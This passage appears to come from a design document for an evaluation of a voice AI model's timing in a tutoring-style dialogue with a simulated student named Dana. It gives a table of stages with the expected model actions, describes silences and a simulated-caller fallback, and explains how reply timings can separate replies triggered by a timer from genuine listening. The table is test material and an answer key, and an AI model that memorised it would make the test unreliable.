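| Name the problem | Dana stopped after "I work Tuesdays and..." | Wait | Check in | Check in |
| List the options | Dana had no more ideas, and the model summed up the three | Advance | Advance | Ask if she is there and offer to compare |
| Compare them | Dana said she was looking up the Saturday times | Wait | Wait | Check in |
| Choose a step | Dana said she had failed this class once | Wait | Check in about what she said | Check in about what she said |
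| Review | Dana confirmed the plan | Close | Close | Close |

The test program plays Dana's recorded lines and then the sound of a quiet room. In half the trials where the model should wait, she starts speaking again at the end of the silence, so the tester can see whether the model interrupts her and whether it uses what she says next.

The tester has to report the system's settings with the score. OpenAI's idle timeout has a minimum of five seconds, so it can't trigger a response after two. A model on that system can still move the dialogue forward promptly if it asks the first comparison question in the same turn as its summary. If the prepared conversation ends with the summary alone, a late advance may be due to the timer rather than the model.

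If the model never leads, Dana can follow the instructions for the simulated caller in *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of customer-service agents. The caller asks a silent agent something like "Hello? Are you still there?" without adding new information. If two such questions get no response, the caller hangs up. This ends the session realistically and keeps Dana from moving it forward herself.

The tester should record what each reply did and when it began, then check how the times differ between finished and unfinished versions of the same stage. If the model always speaks after six seconds, a timer is probably triggering its replies. If it starts the comparison within a second after Dana finishes her list but stays quiet for ten seconds after she asks for time to think, it is using what she said.
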